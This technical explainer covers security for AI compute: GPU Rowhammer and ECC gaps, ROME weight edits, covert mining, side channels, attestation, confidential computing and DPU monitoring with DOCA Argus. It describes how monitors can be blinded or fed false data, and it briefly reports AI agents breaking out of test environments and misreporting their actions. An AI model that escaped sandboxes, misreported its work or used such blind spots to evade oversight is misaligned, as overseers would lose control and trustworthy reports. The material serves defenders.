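The team could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which it owned. It rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore wrongly reports that the attack gained root access with ECC enabled on all four cards. The three rented cards produced bit flips that ECC should be unable to repair, which is good reason to expect the attack to work on them with ECC enabled, but nobody demonstrated it.

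On the A6000 with ECC on, hammering four banks produced 94 double-bit errors that the card detected and one triple-bit error that it did not. As expected with the small Hamming code, the card responded to the triple-bit error by flipping a fourth bit and logging a corrected error, so the program continued with bad data.

NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code, but the researchers inferred from their tests that it uses one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Eight check bits are one too few to correct every single flip in 128 data bits and also detect every double flip. If the inferred sizes are right, some double flips must look like single flips, and silent errors could be more common than a count of triple flips suggests.

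Even a detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. These errors came about once an hour, and Lin and colleagues estimate that if each reset takes 18 minutes, the machine would be out of use for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card had also logged enough errors in one bank to meet NVIDIA's conditions for replacement as defective. An operator might well return it as faulty without considering an attack.

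The silent error led to root access on the host, even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 could also be used to gain root access, but only with the IOMMU off. Detection did not prevent the takeover because the card let programs run for about 10 milliseconds after it found an error, and the final steps took less than one millisecond. An alarm on the double error would come too late to stop the attack, but the operator could still learn from it that the host was no longer trustworthy.

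ECC did slow the attacker down. The whole attack took about a minute on each of the four cards with ECC off. With it on, the attack on the A6000 required about four days of preparation before a final stage of under two minutes, which gives a monitor a much better chance of catching the unusual memory activity.

### Whether data-centre chips are vulnerable

The largest AI systems mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. No one has yet shown a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e in 2025, and the GPUThor team found none on an A30 with HBM2 in 2026. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA also saw none on cards with HBM2e.

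GPUThor also caused no bit flips on three data-centre cards with GDDR6: the A10, which is from the same generation as the four vulnerable cards, and the newer L4 and L40.

These results are encouraging, but the chips may still be vulnerable. The GPUThor team tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of the other cards, using patterns developed for the vulnerable ones. Lin and colleagues say the other cards may not be vulnerable, or may have different built-in defences that require a more sophisticated attack. The memory itself is not immune, since researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips tested outside a GPU.

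There is even less evidence about the HBM3 family in newer accelerators. Neither Toronto team lists an H100 among the cards it tested. In 2025 Lin and colleagues answered "Currently, no" to the question of whether the H100 was affected. They based this prediction on the design of HBM3 chips, which have their own internal ECC that probably masks single flips. However, attacks on CPU memory have overcome this kind of ECC.

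The Next Web also relays a claim that root access "can still work" on the A100, but GPUThor supports this only conditionally. The A100 and later server GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that suffered it, so one bad block need not crash other programs. But they rely on the same class of ECC, so a triple flip would get past it if someone could cause one on these GPUs, which nobody has done so far.

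An operator first needs to know which memory its GPUs use. OSG (2026), an American consortium that pools computing power for researchers, told its members to inventory their GPUs and to start with shared machines that use GDDR6.

### What error counters reveal and miss

NVIDIA changed its advice after GPUThor. It still recommends ECC, but according to OSG's summary of the new guidance, ECC alone should not count as a complete defence. Operators should also turn on the IOMMU and confirm it is working, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update alone won't fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

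NVIDIA's new advice to operators includes monitoring for corrected and uncorrected memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and row remapping, in which a card replaces a damaged row of memory with a spare.

The cards already collect these readings. When a card corrects a single bit flip, it adds one to a counter that any user can read with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard status tool. When it detects a double flip, the driver writes the location of the damaged bytes to the system log. After a reset, the card replaces the affected row with one of the memory bank's eight spare rows. A ninth double flip in the same bank raises a failure flag.

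A jump in corrected errors is the most useful of these signs, because it can come before any harm. An attacker searching for a block with two or three weak bits, which took days on the A6000, will normally cause many single flips along the way. If ECC is on, each flip the card repairs should add to the count.

The counters have several blind spots:

- With ECC off, the card doesn't check for flipped bits, so there are no errors to count. The cloud cards that most needed monitoring were in this state.
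- A triple flip that the card "repairs" into a wrong value adds one to the count of corrected errors, exactly as a real repair does. It triggers no row remapping.
- The corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops, according to Lin and colleagues. With ECC off, GPUThor flipped an average of more than 14,000 bits in each A6000 bank it hammered, so a determined attack could exhaust the counter quickly.
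- Memory with internal ECC, such as HBM3, repairs some flips before the GPU sees them, which makes errors less visible from outside.

A miscorrected triple bit flip appears in the log as a routine repair, although The Next Web writes that it "leaves no trace". A monitor can't identify the bad repair from the repair counter, but it can treat an unusual run of repairs as a reason to distrust the card and compare the weights in its memory with a clean copy. It should also read the counter often enough to catch the initial rise, because software that only checks for change won't flag a counter stuck at several thousand.

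A failing memory chip can produce the same readings as an attack, and a burst of errors usually does come from a bad part. Knowing which program was running at the time may help distinguish the two. Errors that follow one tenant's job from card to card are more likely to come from the job than the hardware, while errors that stay on one card regardless of who is using it suggest a hardware fault.

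Memory activity counters could provide separate evidence of hammering, which requires a long series of rapid memory accesses with little useful arithmetic. That pattern is unusual for an AI workload, and detectors built on performance counters look for such anomalies.

### Changing weights without flipping a bit

An attacker who can write to GPU memory can change a model's weights directly, without Rowhammer. ECC doesn't detect the change, and its error counters don't increase, because the memory stores new check bits to match whatever a program writes.

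This was the situation in Stealthium's laboratory test, which Stojaczyk and Tinoco published in October 2026. Their malicious library used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique published in 2022 for changing a single fact in a language model. Mithril Security had already used ROME to make PoisonGPT, a doctored model built as a demonstration.

ROME changes one of the model's many weight matrices. If *W* is the original matrix, the edited one is

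$$W' = W + uv^{T}$$

where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. When the model processes an input *x*, the matrix produces

$$W'x = Wx + u\,(v \cdot x)$$

The extra term depends on *v · x*, which measures how strongly the input matches the pattern *v*. It is large for a question about the chosen subject, which changes the answer, and close to zero for most other questions, so the model otherwise behaves almost as before. An operator who tested the model with a few hundred general questions would probably miss the edit, but a question about the altered subject would reveal it at once.

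The same formula shows why direct comparison works well. Adding *uvᵀ* to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns normally makes a small change to almost all of its nearly 17 million entries, so a checksum, a short number computed from a block of data, would come out different. Rowhammer may change only one bit among billions, but a checksum that covers that bit would also catch the change.

Checking the weights also need not add much overhead. A model that uses all its weights for every token already reads them from memory hundreds of times in a typical reply, so one full check adds about as much memory traffic as generating one more token, plus the arithmetic for the checksum. Finding a trustworthy place to run the check is harder. A program on the host can request a checksum from the GPU, but an intruder who controls the host could report the expected value regardless of what was in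 the GPU's memory.

Stealthium's sensor relied mainly on a different trace, the extra GPU kernels that made the edit. Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe further work on detecting the weight changes themselves. But legitimate software also edits weights in memory. Many operators adapt a model to a customer by adding a small set of trained adjustments, which may have much the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. A monitor would therefore need a record of which edits the operator had approved.

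The test is weak evidence about detection in practice because Stealthium chose both the attack and the tool to catch it, and the model answered only a few questions.

### Covert mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by repeating a calculation until its result meets a set condition. The work suits GPUs, and someone who mines on another person's machines avoids paying for the chips and electricity. The miner may be an intruder, an employee, or a customer who rented the servers with a stolen account.

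Attackers have been publicly reported mining cryptocurrency on hijacked AI servers, whereas public reports of Rowhammer on GPUs are limited to the laboratory. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had broken into clusters running Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, and installed mining software on some of them. They got in through an exposed software interface, without needing a hardware flaw.

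Mining is also the easiest of the four threats to detect from outside the host. The simplest check is to compare power draw with the list of scheduled jobs, because a server drawing full power with no job scheduled is suspicious. On a busy server, the pattern of load can help distinguish mining from AI work. Chatbot traffic rises and falls with the number of users, and training produces regular pauses and bursts of traffic as the GPUs exchange results. Miners usually run each GPU separately at a steady load, with only brief messages to a mining service. They also seldom multiply matrices, which AI models spend most of their time doing.

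A miner can make these signs fainter, but usually earns less by doing so. Even when a cloud operator correctly identifies mining, it may not be an attack, because some customers rent GPUs to mine under contracts that allow it.

### Secrets that leak without a break-in

GPUBreach obtained weights and keys by breaking the barrier between users, but secrets can also leak while that barrier is intact, for example when a GPU fails to clear its memory between programs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that a program on some GPUs could read data left in memory by another program and use it to reconstruct a language model's replies. The program reading the data made no forbidden access that a monitor could flag.

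Side channels reveal less at a time but can be harder to close. When a GPU runs a neural network, layers of different types and sizes take different amounts of time and draw different amounts of current. An attacker who measures the timing and current as the layers run may be able to work out the model's structure, such as how many layers it has and how large they are. Knowing the structure is much less useful than having the weights, but it can be a trade secret and helps anyone who wants to build a copy.

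To exploit power and electromagnetic leaks, an attacker usually has to be near the machine, though not inside it. In 2022 Maia and colleagues placed a cheap magnetic sensor near a GPU's power cable and recovered the structure of the neural networks it was running. Attackers can exploit timing leaks from further away. A tenant sharing a GPU can measure how much its own programs slow down and infer something about the other tenant's work. GPUThor lists earlier attacks of this kind that revealed model parameters and the contents of a user's screen, and one that worked over the NVLink connection between GPUs.

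Chatbot replies can leak through encrypted network traffic. Chatbots often send replies one token at a time, and encryption hides each token's text but not always its length. Weiss and colleagues used those lengths in 2024 to reconstruct 29 per cent of an AI assistant's replies and identify the topic of 55 per cent. The attack only required recording encrypted traffic, so sensors in the server would have had nothing to detect. The remedy was to change how the service sends its replies, for example by padding each token to hide its length.

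A spy who runs a program on the same GPU gives a monitor more evidence than one who attaches a sensor to a power cable. A tenant that measures the same small operation thousands of times a second, and does little else, looks unlike a customer running a model. The sensor produces no such pattern, so someone would have to find it by inspecting the room.

### Readings that help both sides

An attacker can infer a model's structure from the current that the hardware draws, and an operator can use the same measurement to detect that a server is mining cryptocurrency when it should be training a model. Performance counters can also serve both purposes, and they are more precise. Memory-read counts detailed enough to expose a tampered GPU kernel also reveal a good deal about legitimate kernels.

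Vendors have restricted access to performance counters because attackers can use them to spy on other programs. In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Riverside used NVIDIA's counters to identify the websites a user visited and to learn about a neural network running on the same GPU. NVIDIA responded in 2019 by changing its drivers so that, by default, only administrators could read the counters.

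Restricting the counters to administrators protects tenants from one another but complicates monitoring. A security tool that needs the counters must now run with administrator rights, which makes it a more valuable target. On a bare-metal server, the tenant is the administrator, so a malicious tenant has access to the counters while the cloud operator may have none.

Ordinary users can often still access less detailed readings, including the count of corrected memory errors. Lin and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this count to check whether hammering is working, and an administrator can use it to detect hammering. Blocking ordinary users from reading the count would be sensible but would not fully solve the problem. The GPUThor team found that a GPU kernel finished a few milliseconds late whenever the card corrected an error during its run, because the card was reporting the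 new count to the driver. The attacker could get the same information from the delay.

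## Proving what a machine has loaded: secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

An intruder who replaced an accelerator's firmware could make its telemetry look healthy, so an operator needs evidence of what a machine has loaded before relying on its readings. Secure boot and attestation provide that evidence, and confidential computing depends on both.

### The root of trust

Each program that starts on a machine can check the next one, but nothing checks the first. Engineers call the component at the start of this sequence the *root of trust* because everyone has to trust it unchecked. It is usually a small program in read-only memory and a secret key that the manufacturer burned into the chip. An intruder can't rewrite the program remotely, but the manufacturer can't repair it either, which is a good reason to keep it small.

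Secure boot extends that trust to the rest of the firmware through digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each firmware file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since signing. The root of trust runs the first file only if its signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next file, and so on.

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of how this works on its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the H100's boot sequence from patents, forum posts and a modified driver. Several small processors inside the GPU start in turn. One of them, the Foundation Security Processor, checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip.

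That firmware ships with the driver, which puts it in ordinary host memory, where an intruder could alter it. The Foundation Security Processor copies the firmware and checks its signature before running it, so an altered version should fail the check. But an old version with a known flaw would still have a valid signature and would pass unless the GPU also refused old versions.

### The measurement chain

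Secure boot can block unsigned firmware, but it doesn't tell a remote party which signed version is running. For that, the machine measures each component before running it. The measurement is a hash, a fixed-length number calculated from the component's contents.

Many machines combine their measurements in a register that starts at zero. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice. It can only add a measurement, according to this rule:

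$$\text{new value} = \text{hash}(\text{old value} \parallel \text{measurement of the next component})$$

The symbol ∥ means that the two numbers are joined end to end. This example uses a toy hash that divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder, written with two digits. Each of the three components has three bytes. In the last column, someone has changed the second byte of the boot firmware from 45 to 46.

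| Component | Bytes | Measurement | Register, original | Register, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | 12 45 80 | 32 (35 after the change) | hash(0032) = 32 | hash(0035) = 35 |
| Device firmware | 07 31 66 | 28 | hash(3228) = 27 | hash(3528) = 36 |
| Operating system | 50 19 23 | 45 | hash(2745) = 29 | hash(3645) = 56 |

The device firmware and operating system are the same in both cases, but the final value is 56 instead of 29. The final value also depends on the loading order, so loading the original components with the last two swapped gives 63.

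The toy hash would not stop an intruder. After the change, a false measurement of 18 for the operating system would bring the register back to 29, because 3618 also leaves a remainder of 29. Real systems use hashes for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a number. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, for instance, uses SHA-384, which produces 384-bit hashes. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one hash covers the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can change, and another covers the firmware that runs afterwards.

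A single final value shows that something changed but not what. Keeping several values helps identify the change, and the H100's report has room for 64 records. Some values also differ between healthy machines. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* gives expected values only for registers that stay the same across machines and configurations, so operators who want to check the others have to record their own.

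### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose an AI developer wants to run a secret model on a rented H100. The developer encrypts the weights and withholds the key until a verifier, a program that may run on a remote server, has confirmed the machine's state. The steps below combine Gu and colleagues' account with the procedure in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU must include the nonce in its answer, so an intruder can't replay a report from last week.
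2. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce, its measurements, and the versions of its driver and firmware. It signs the report with a key derived from the secret in the chip and from measurements of its firmware. Different firmware at that stage would produce a different key.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that links the signing key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the last certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
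4. The verifier downloads reference values for those versions of the driver and firmware, checks NVIDIA's signature on them, and compares them with the measurements in the report.
5. The verifier makes similar checks on the CPU, the operating system and the developer's own software.
6. If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key to the machine over an encrypted connection. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer users.

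An attestation result includes the outcomes of individual checks as well as an overall pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate entries for whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, whether secure boot was on and whether GPU debugging was enabled. A security team can therefore tell an expired certificate from altered firmware, which require very different responses.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its identity, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. It also offers a remote verification service, which its reference design uses by default. A customer can run the verifier locally, but that still checks the GPU against values NVIDIA chose. Attestation therefore moves trust from the cloud operator to the chip's manufacturer. This usually benefits a tenant, who already has to trust the manufacturer's hardware.

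### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing is meant to stop the cloud operator from reading the weights after the machine decrypts them. Without that protection, key release would achieve little. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that can share a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never has.

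NVIDIA introduced GPU support for confidential computing with the H100. In confidential mode, the GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reading it. Data travels encrypted between the CPU and the GPU, through shared memory that the host can see. The weights and users' questions are unencrypted inside the protected region because the GPU has to calculate with them, so their safety there depends on the firewall.

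To test how much the host can still read in confidential mode, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the address range that a host normally uses to inspect the GPU's control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent returned a value. With it on, only 1,042 positions (0.02 per cent) did, and almost all the others returned zero. The researchers asked NVIDIA why the host needs those 1,042 positions.

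Confidential mode should also block the attack Eclypsium demonstrated, in which a hijacked DPU rewrote a model's weights in memory. It also reduces the risk from other tenants, who can't hammer a GPU's memory while someone else is using it, because NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* does not support splitting a GPU between virtual machines in this mode.

### What stays visible

Confidential computing protects secrecy and integrity but does not guarantee availability. The host still schedules the virtual machine, supplies its power and carries its network traffic, and can turn it off at any time.

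Some details of the GPU's work are also exposed. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its management commands but leaves the surrounding queue information readable. A hostile host could follow the progress of those commands, and might be able to reorder or suppress some of them. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer, so an observer might infer the size of a larger transfer from its timing.

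The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information and disguising the timing. Disguising the timing would also hide it from an operator who used it for monitoring. They could not assess the channel that launches GPU kernels and carries the weights, because its software is closed-source, so the absence of a known leak there is weak evidence that it is secure.

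### Newer hardware: Blackwell and Rubin

On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the protection also covers traffic between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up that encrypts both the PCIe connection to the CPU and the NVLink connections between GPUs. Hopper, the previous generation, could assign all of a server's GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but left their NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed.

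Confidential mode barely slows calculations, but it greatly slows data transfer between CPU and GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on a Blackwell B300 at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The transfer rate for a single program fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and a language-model service's output fell by 13 to 27 per cent. Most of these figures come from single runs, because the researchers had the machine for a limited time.

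NVIDIA reports a minimal loss of throughput on the same type of server, but with a different model and with serving software tuned for confidential mode. Yin and Wang's results suggest that tuning accounts for much of the difference, since changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 per cent of the lost output in their main test.

The slower transfers also affect monitoring. In one test, a tiny copy from GPU to CPU took 40 microseconds in confidential mode and 17 without it. A monitor that used timings from ordinary mode as its baseline could flag every confidential workload as abnormal.

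Tenants that use several GPUs face a more serious gap in what they can verify. On a B300 server, the cloud operator can divide eight GPUs into groups and assign each to a different confidential tenant. Yin and Wang found that a tenant could verify its own GPUs but not the routing tables that direct NVLink traffic or the software that set up the groups. The tenant has to trust the operator for both, although the main reason to use confidential computing is to avoid trusting the operator.

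NVIDIA's next platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to extend protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Attesting so many parts as one machine is a separate problem. In a June talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, listed relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still had to solve. A verifier needs evidence that ties the parts together, because 72 genuine attestation reports don't prove that the GPUs are in the same rack or that they are the ones running the customer's model.

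### Is an attested machine a safe machine?

A valid attestation report is good evidence that a genuine GPU loaded approved firmware in an approved configuration. Whether the machine is trustworthy also depends on how good the approved code is and what has happened since it loaded. NVIDIA's marketing page *Confidential AI Solutions* therefore goes too far when it says that attestation can "verify the trustworthiness of compute assets".

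Approved code can be faulty. A server with the vulnerable version of NVIDIA's Container Toolkit would have matched any reference values that listed that version. The verifier would have kept accepting it until someone discovered the flaw and removed the version from the list.

The developer's own software can also be compromised before anyone measures it. If a developer unknowingly built a poisoned package, such as torchtriton, into a software image and signed it, the image would still match its reference values. But attestation would detect a malicious library that an intruder added later to the stored image, because the measurement would change.

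The largest gap is that what is running may differ from what was loaded. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in an approved program and changes its code or data in memory, the recorded measurement normally stays the same. A new report would have a fresh nonce and a valid signature, but the old measurements.

GPU attestation provides even less evidence about a model's weights. NVIDIA creates the reference values when it builds each driver and firmware version, so they can't cover weights that a customer loads afterwards.

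| Event | Would a fresh attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the GPU's firmware | Yes, if secure boot has not already blocked it |
| Someone enables the GPU's debugging facilities | Yes |
| Researchers find a flaw in the approved driver | Only once the verifier stops accepting that version |
| The developer signs an image containing a poisoned package | No |
| An intruder exploits an approved program and edits the weights in memory | No |
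| The operator misroutes a B300 tenant's NVLink traffic | No |
| A tenant mines cryptocurrency in a valid virtual machine | Only if the operator also checks which software the tenant loaded |

The system also depends on the CPU, which runs the confidential virtual machine that checks the GPU and holds its keys. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on the connection between a CPU and its memory that also undermines GPU attestation, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both place such physical attacks outside the scope of the companies' protections, and AMD plans no fix.

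Restarting the machine from an approved image before each attestation would remove changes made only in memory, although the intruder could return through the same flaw. In Yin and Wang's tests, loading a large open model in confidential mode took 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with an improved loader. A nightly restart would therefore cause little downtime for a model of that size.

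Researchers are also trying to attest what a program does after it has loaded. In control-flow attestation, the machine produces signed evidence of the path a program took through its code, so a verifier can notice when an intruder has diverted it. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards this for programs that run across a CPU and a GPU. The approach is promising for detecting hijacked code but probably poor at detecting altered weights, because a language model usually runs much the same GPU kernels whatever its weights are. An edited model could therefore give a different answer while following an approved path.

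### When secrecy blocks the monitor

Continuous monitoring could cover some of what attestation misses, but confidential computing blocks many of the sensors it would use. A security tool on the host can't read the virtual machine's memory, and a DPU can't inspect it by DMA. The H100 also turns off its performance counters in confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its profiling software confirms that profiling does not work on a GPU in any confidential mode.

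This is partly deliberate. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that operators should receive "enough signal to debug availability, not enough to reconstruct confidential payloads". Operators can still see the health of the server and GPU, the firmware state and the attestation results. The model's provider decides which events the workload reports, and the operator decides whether to collect them. This works well when the provider is honest and does not trust the operator, but a tenant who is secretly mining cryptocurrency can choose to report nothing.

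The conflict is much milder when one company controls both the model and the host software. NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which an AI developer runs its own software on a dedicated host and shuts out only the infrastructure owner. The developer can then install whatever monitoring it likes on the host.

When the parties distrust each other, one solution is to run the monitor inside the protected virtual machine. It could compare the weights with a clean copy or record which GPU kernels the software launches, without showing either to the operator. The monitor would be part of the measured image, so attestation could prove it had loaded. An operator could refuse to connect a tenant's machine to the network without that proof, much as a developer refuses to release a key.

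But the monitor would share a virtual machine with the software it was watching. An intruder who took over the virtual machine could disable the monitor, and a later attestation would still list it as loaded. Requiring the monitor to send regular signed messages would reveal if it had stopped, but not necessarily if the intruder had altered it to report that all was well.

The monitor's output also has to satisfy both sides. A tenant won't want raw readings sent out, because they might reveal the model, so the monitor could export only alarms from a short, fixed list. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a similar arrangement for attestation, in which the key server's attestation logs go to the security team's log system without any of the users' data.

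Limiting the size of alarms protects large secrets better than small ones. A malicious monitor that could send one byte a minute, disguised as an alarm, would need more than a million years to leak 670 GB of weights, but only 32 minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key. If the tenant stored its encrypted weights on the operator's disks, the operator could then use the key to decrypt them. Both parties therefore need to inspect the monitor's code and agree on what can trigger each alarm, and the monitor should have no access to keys.

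An alarm is also hard to investigate. NVIDIA's template allows no remote login or administrator shell in the confidential virtual machine, which keeps out the operator's analysts as well as intruders. The operator can cut off the tenant or ask for an explanation, but it can't look inside to check whether the alarm was real.

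## Watching a server from a separate processor

On a server without encrypted memory, an operator can inspect the host from another processor in the same machine, such as the data processing unit (DPU). An intruder who controls the host can disable security software running on it but does not automatically control a monitor on the DPU.

Misbehaving AI agents have strengthened the case for monitoring servers from a separate processor. NVIDIA (2026) launched a monitoring platform for agents in September, after several leading AI developers reported that agents had broken out of test environments. Some of the agents had also misreported what they did, so a monitor that relied on their accounts would have recorded false information.

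Running the monitor on a separate processor protects its code, but the monitor still relies on data from the host's memory. An intruder who controls the host's operating system also controls what it writes to memory, and may be able to mislead the monitor without touching the DPU. NVIDIA is too confident when it writes that detection remains intact after an intruder compromises the operating system, because the detection software may be intact but reading false data.

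### How Argus inspects a host

DOCA Argus is NVIDIA's memory-inspection software for BlueField DPUs. The steps below combine NVIDIA's product description with the manual, NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*.

1. **Identify the operating system.** Argus works out which version of the Linux kernel the host is running.
2. **Load a map.** Each version arranges its records differently, so Argus needs a file that lists where the records are and what each part means. It tests the map against the host's memory and tries another if the first doesn't fit.
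3. **Read the memory.** The DPU copies selected parts of host memory by DMA, without using the host's CPU. Researchers confirmed on an older BlueField-2 that the DPU's processor can do this, in *Characterizing Off-path SmartNIC for Accelerating Distributed Systems* (2022).
4. **Rebuild the picture.** From the copied bytes, Argus reconstructs a list of processes (running programs), with their libraries, open files, network connections and containers.
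5. **Compare it with a reference profile.** Argus checks the hash of each program and library against an approved list. It also checks where each program was started from, with which instructions, and how it behaves.
6. **Report.** Argus records ordinary changes as "events" and suspected threats as "alerts". It can send both to a security team's systems, but by default it only logs them on the DPU.

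The comparison suits AI services because operators usually run them in containers, and containers made from the same image should all run the same few programs. An office computer has no fixed set of programs because people install their own software on it.

Argus scans at intervals, which the administrator can set in milliseconds, seconds or minutes. If scans take place every *T* seconds and a process starts at a random moment and lasts *d* seconds, the chance that at least one scan finds it running is

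$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

If Argus scans every five seconds, it has a one-in-ten chance of finding a command that runs for half a second. Scanning more often would raise that chance but give the DPU more work.

NVIDIA advertises detection "up to 1,000x faster" than agentless security tools, which install nothing on the host. It does not name a rival product or describe a test. Many agentless tools examine copies of a server's disk at long intervals, so the claim may be less impressive than it sounds. A monitor 1,000 times as fast as a daily scan would report about every 86 seconds.

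### Turning raw memory into meaning

An ordinary security program can get a list of running processes from the operating system, but a DPU gets only memory addresses and the values stored at them. Security researchers call this problem the semantic gap.

Suppose Linux stored four facts about each process in consecutive positions: its number, its name, the number of the process that started it, and the position of the next record. If the first record starts at position 200, Argus might read:

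| Position | Value | Meaning according to the map |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41 | Process number |
| 201 | python3 | Name |
| 202 | 1 | Started by process 1 |
| 203 | 560 | Next record is at 560 |
| 560 | 97 | Process number |
| 561 | sh | Name |
| 562 | 41 | Started by process 41 |
| 563 | 0 | End of list |

Argus could conclude that a Python program had started a shell, a program that carries out typed commands.

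Suppose a Linux update adds a fifth fact after the process number, which moves the rest of the record down one place. With the old map, Argus would read the new fact as the name and "python3" as the parent's number. It would then look for the next record at position 1 and find nothing useful.

Real process records have hundreds of fields, so Argus needs an accurate map. If it cannot find a suitable one automatically, administrators have to build one themselves and repeat the work after each kernel update. An operator that updated thousands of servers at once could lose monitoring on all of them until the new map was ready. Argus logs an error when no map fits, but the operator will miss it unless someone is collecting the logs.

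The positions in real records are also virtual addresses, which the CPU converts to physical locations using several levels of lookup tables. Argus has to find those tables and do the same conversion. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*, an early version supported only four levels, although some servers use five, and only x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. That version could not have monitored NVIDIA's own GB300 rack, which has Arm processors. NVIDIA later added Arm support, according to its *Changes and New Features*.

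The host keeps running during a scan, so if Linux removes a process partway through, Argus may follow an address to a record that no longer exists. A second scan would usually resolve the error.

### A shell in an inference container

Suppose a container only serves a language model, and its main program is process 41 in the table above. An intruder exploits a flaw in the serving software and starts a reverse shell, which is a shell that takes its commands from a computer elsewhere on the internet.

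At the next scan, Argus finds process 97. The shell came with the container's image, as shells often do, so its hash is on the approved list. The other evidence is more useful:

| Finding | Expected? | Alert in NVIDIA's manual |
|---|---|---|
| The shell's hash matches the image | Yes | None |
| Its starting instructions differ from the image's | No | "Binary Executed Not as Intended", high severity |
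| Its input comes from a remote computer | No | "Reverse Shell Detected", high severity |
| It then starts a program that was never in the image | No | "Foreign Binary Executed", high severity |

A monitor that compared only hashes would have missed the shell. The record also shows that process 41 started it, which suggests the attacker got in through the serving software.

An engineer who opens a shell to fix a fault might also trigger the alert about starting instructions. The remote input is better evidence of an attack, because engineers normally connect through the software that manages the containers.

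An intruder who took over process 41 without starting another program would leave weaker evidence. Argus can raise a medium-severity alert when a program makes an area of its memory executable, which lets the CPU run the contents as code. But some AI software compiles code as it runs, which can look the same.

Argus's list of alerts is a good guide to what it looks for, but neither NVIDIA's manual nor its product description gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so operators have to measure its accuracy themselves. The product is also new. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus* (2025) lists a first version from September 2025 and the latest from September 2026.

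### What Argus misses on the GPU

Argus monitors the host, not the GPU. The manual's full list of the data it collects covers processes, threads, open files, network connections, areas of process memory, programs and libraries, but not GPU memory or GPU kernels.

Argus also misses commands on their way to the GPU. NVIDIA says Argus reads only the operating system's own records, which protects users' privacy. Those records don't include the driver's lists of GPU commands, which are in the application's memory.

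Argus therefore covers only some of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. It could have flagged Stealthium's malicious library as foreign to the container, but not the altered weights. It could easily flag a cryptocurrency miner installed by an intruder, because the program would be unapproved, but a tenant's own mining software might be on the tenant's approved list. In Eclypsium's attack, the intruder controlled a DPU or BMC. If it was the DPU, Argus would have been running on the processor the intruder controlled.

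A different program on the DPU could, in principle, inspect GPU memory. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read it by DMA when confidential computing is off. They warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake the results, because the reads pass through several other components. The monitor would also have to know where the weights were, and the driver and the serving software hold that information.

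The DPU also can't monitor all network traffic. WWT, a technology company that builds systems with NVIDIA, reports that DPUs don't carry traffic between GPUs over NVLink or training traffic over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. The InfiniBand traffic uses separate network cards, and a Vera Rubin tray has four of these beside each DPU. Argus can collect some information about InfiniBand connections from host memory, but the DPU can't inspect the data sent over them.

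### Blocking access to files

A DPU that handles a server's storage traffic can refuse requests as well as report them. DOCA Vault makes remote storage appear to the host as a local drive, so every request for a file passes through the DPU. Argus supplies information about the process making the request. Vault then checks whether that process may open, read or write that file.

In the shell example, a policy might allow only the serving program to read the weights. If the shell tried to read them, Vault would block the attempt, and the blocked attempt would be good evidence of an intrusion. Vault can also restrict which programs may run and prevent them from creating new files.

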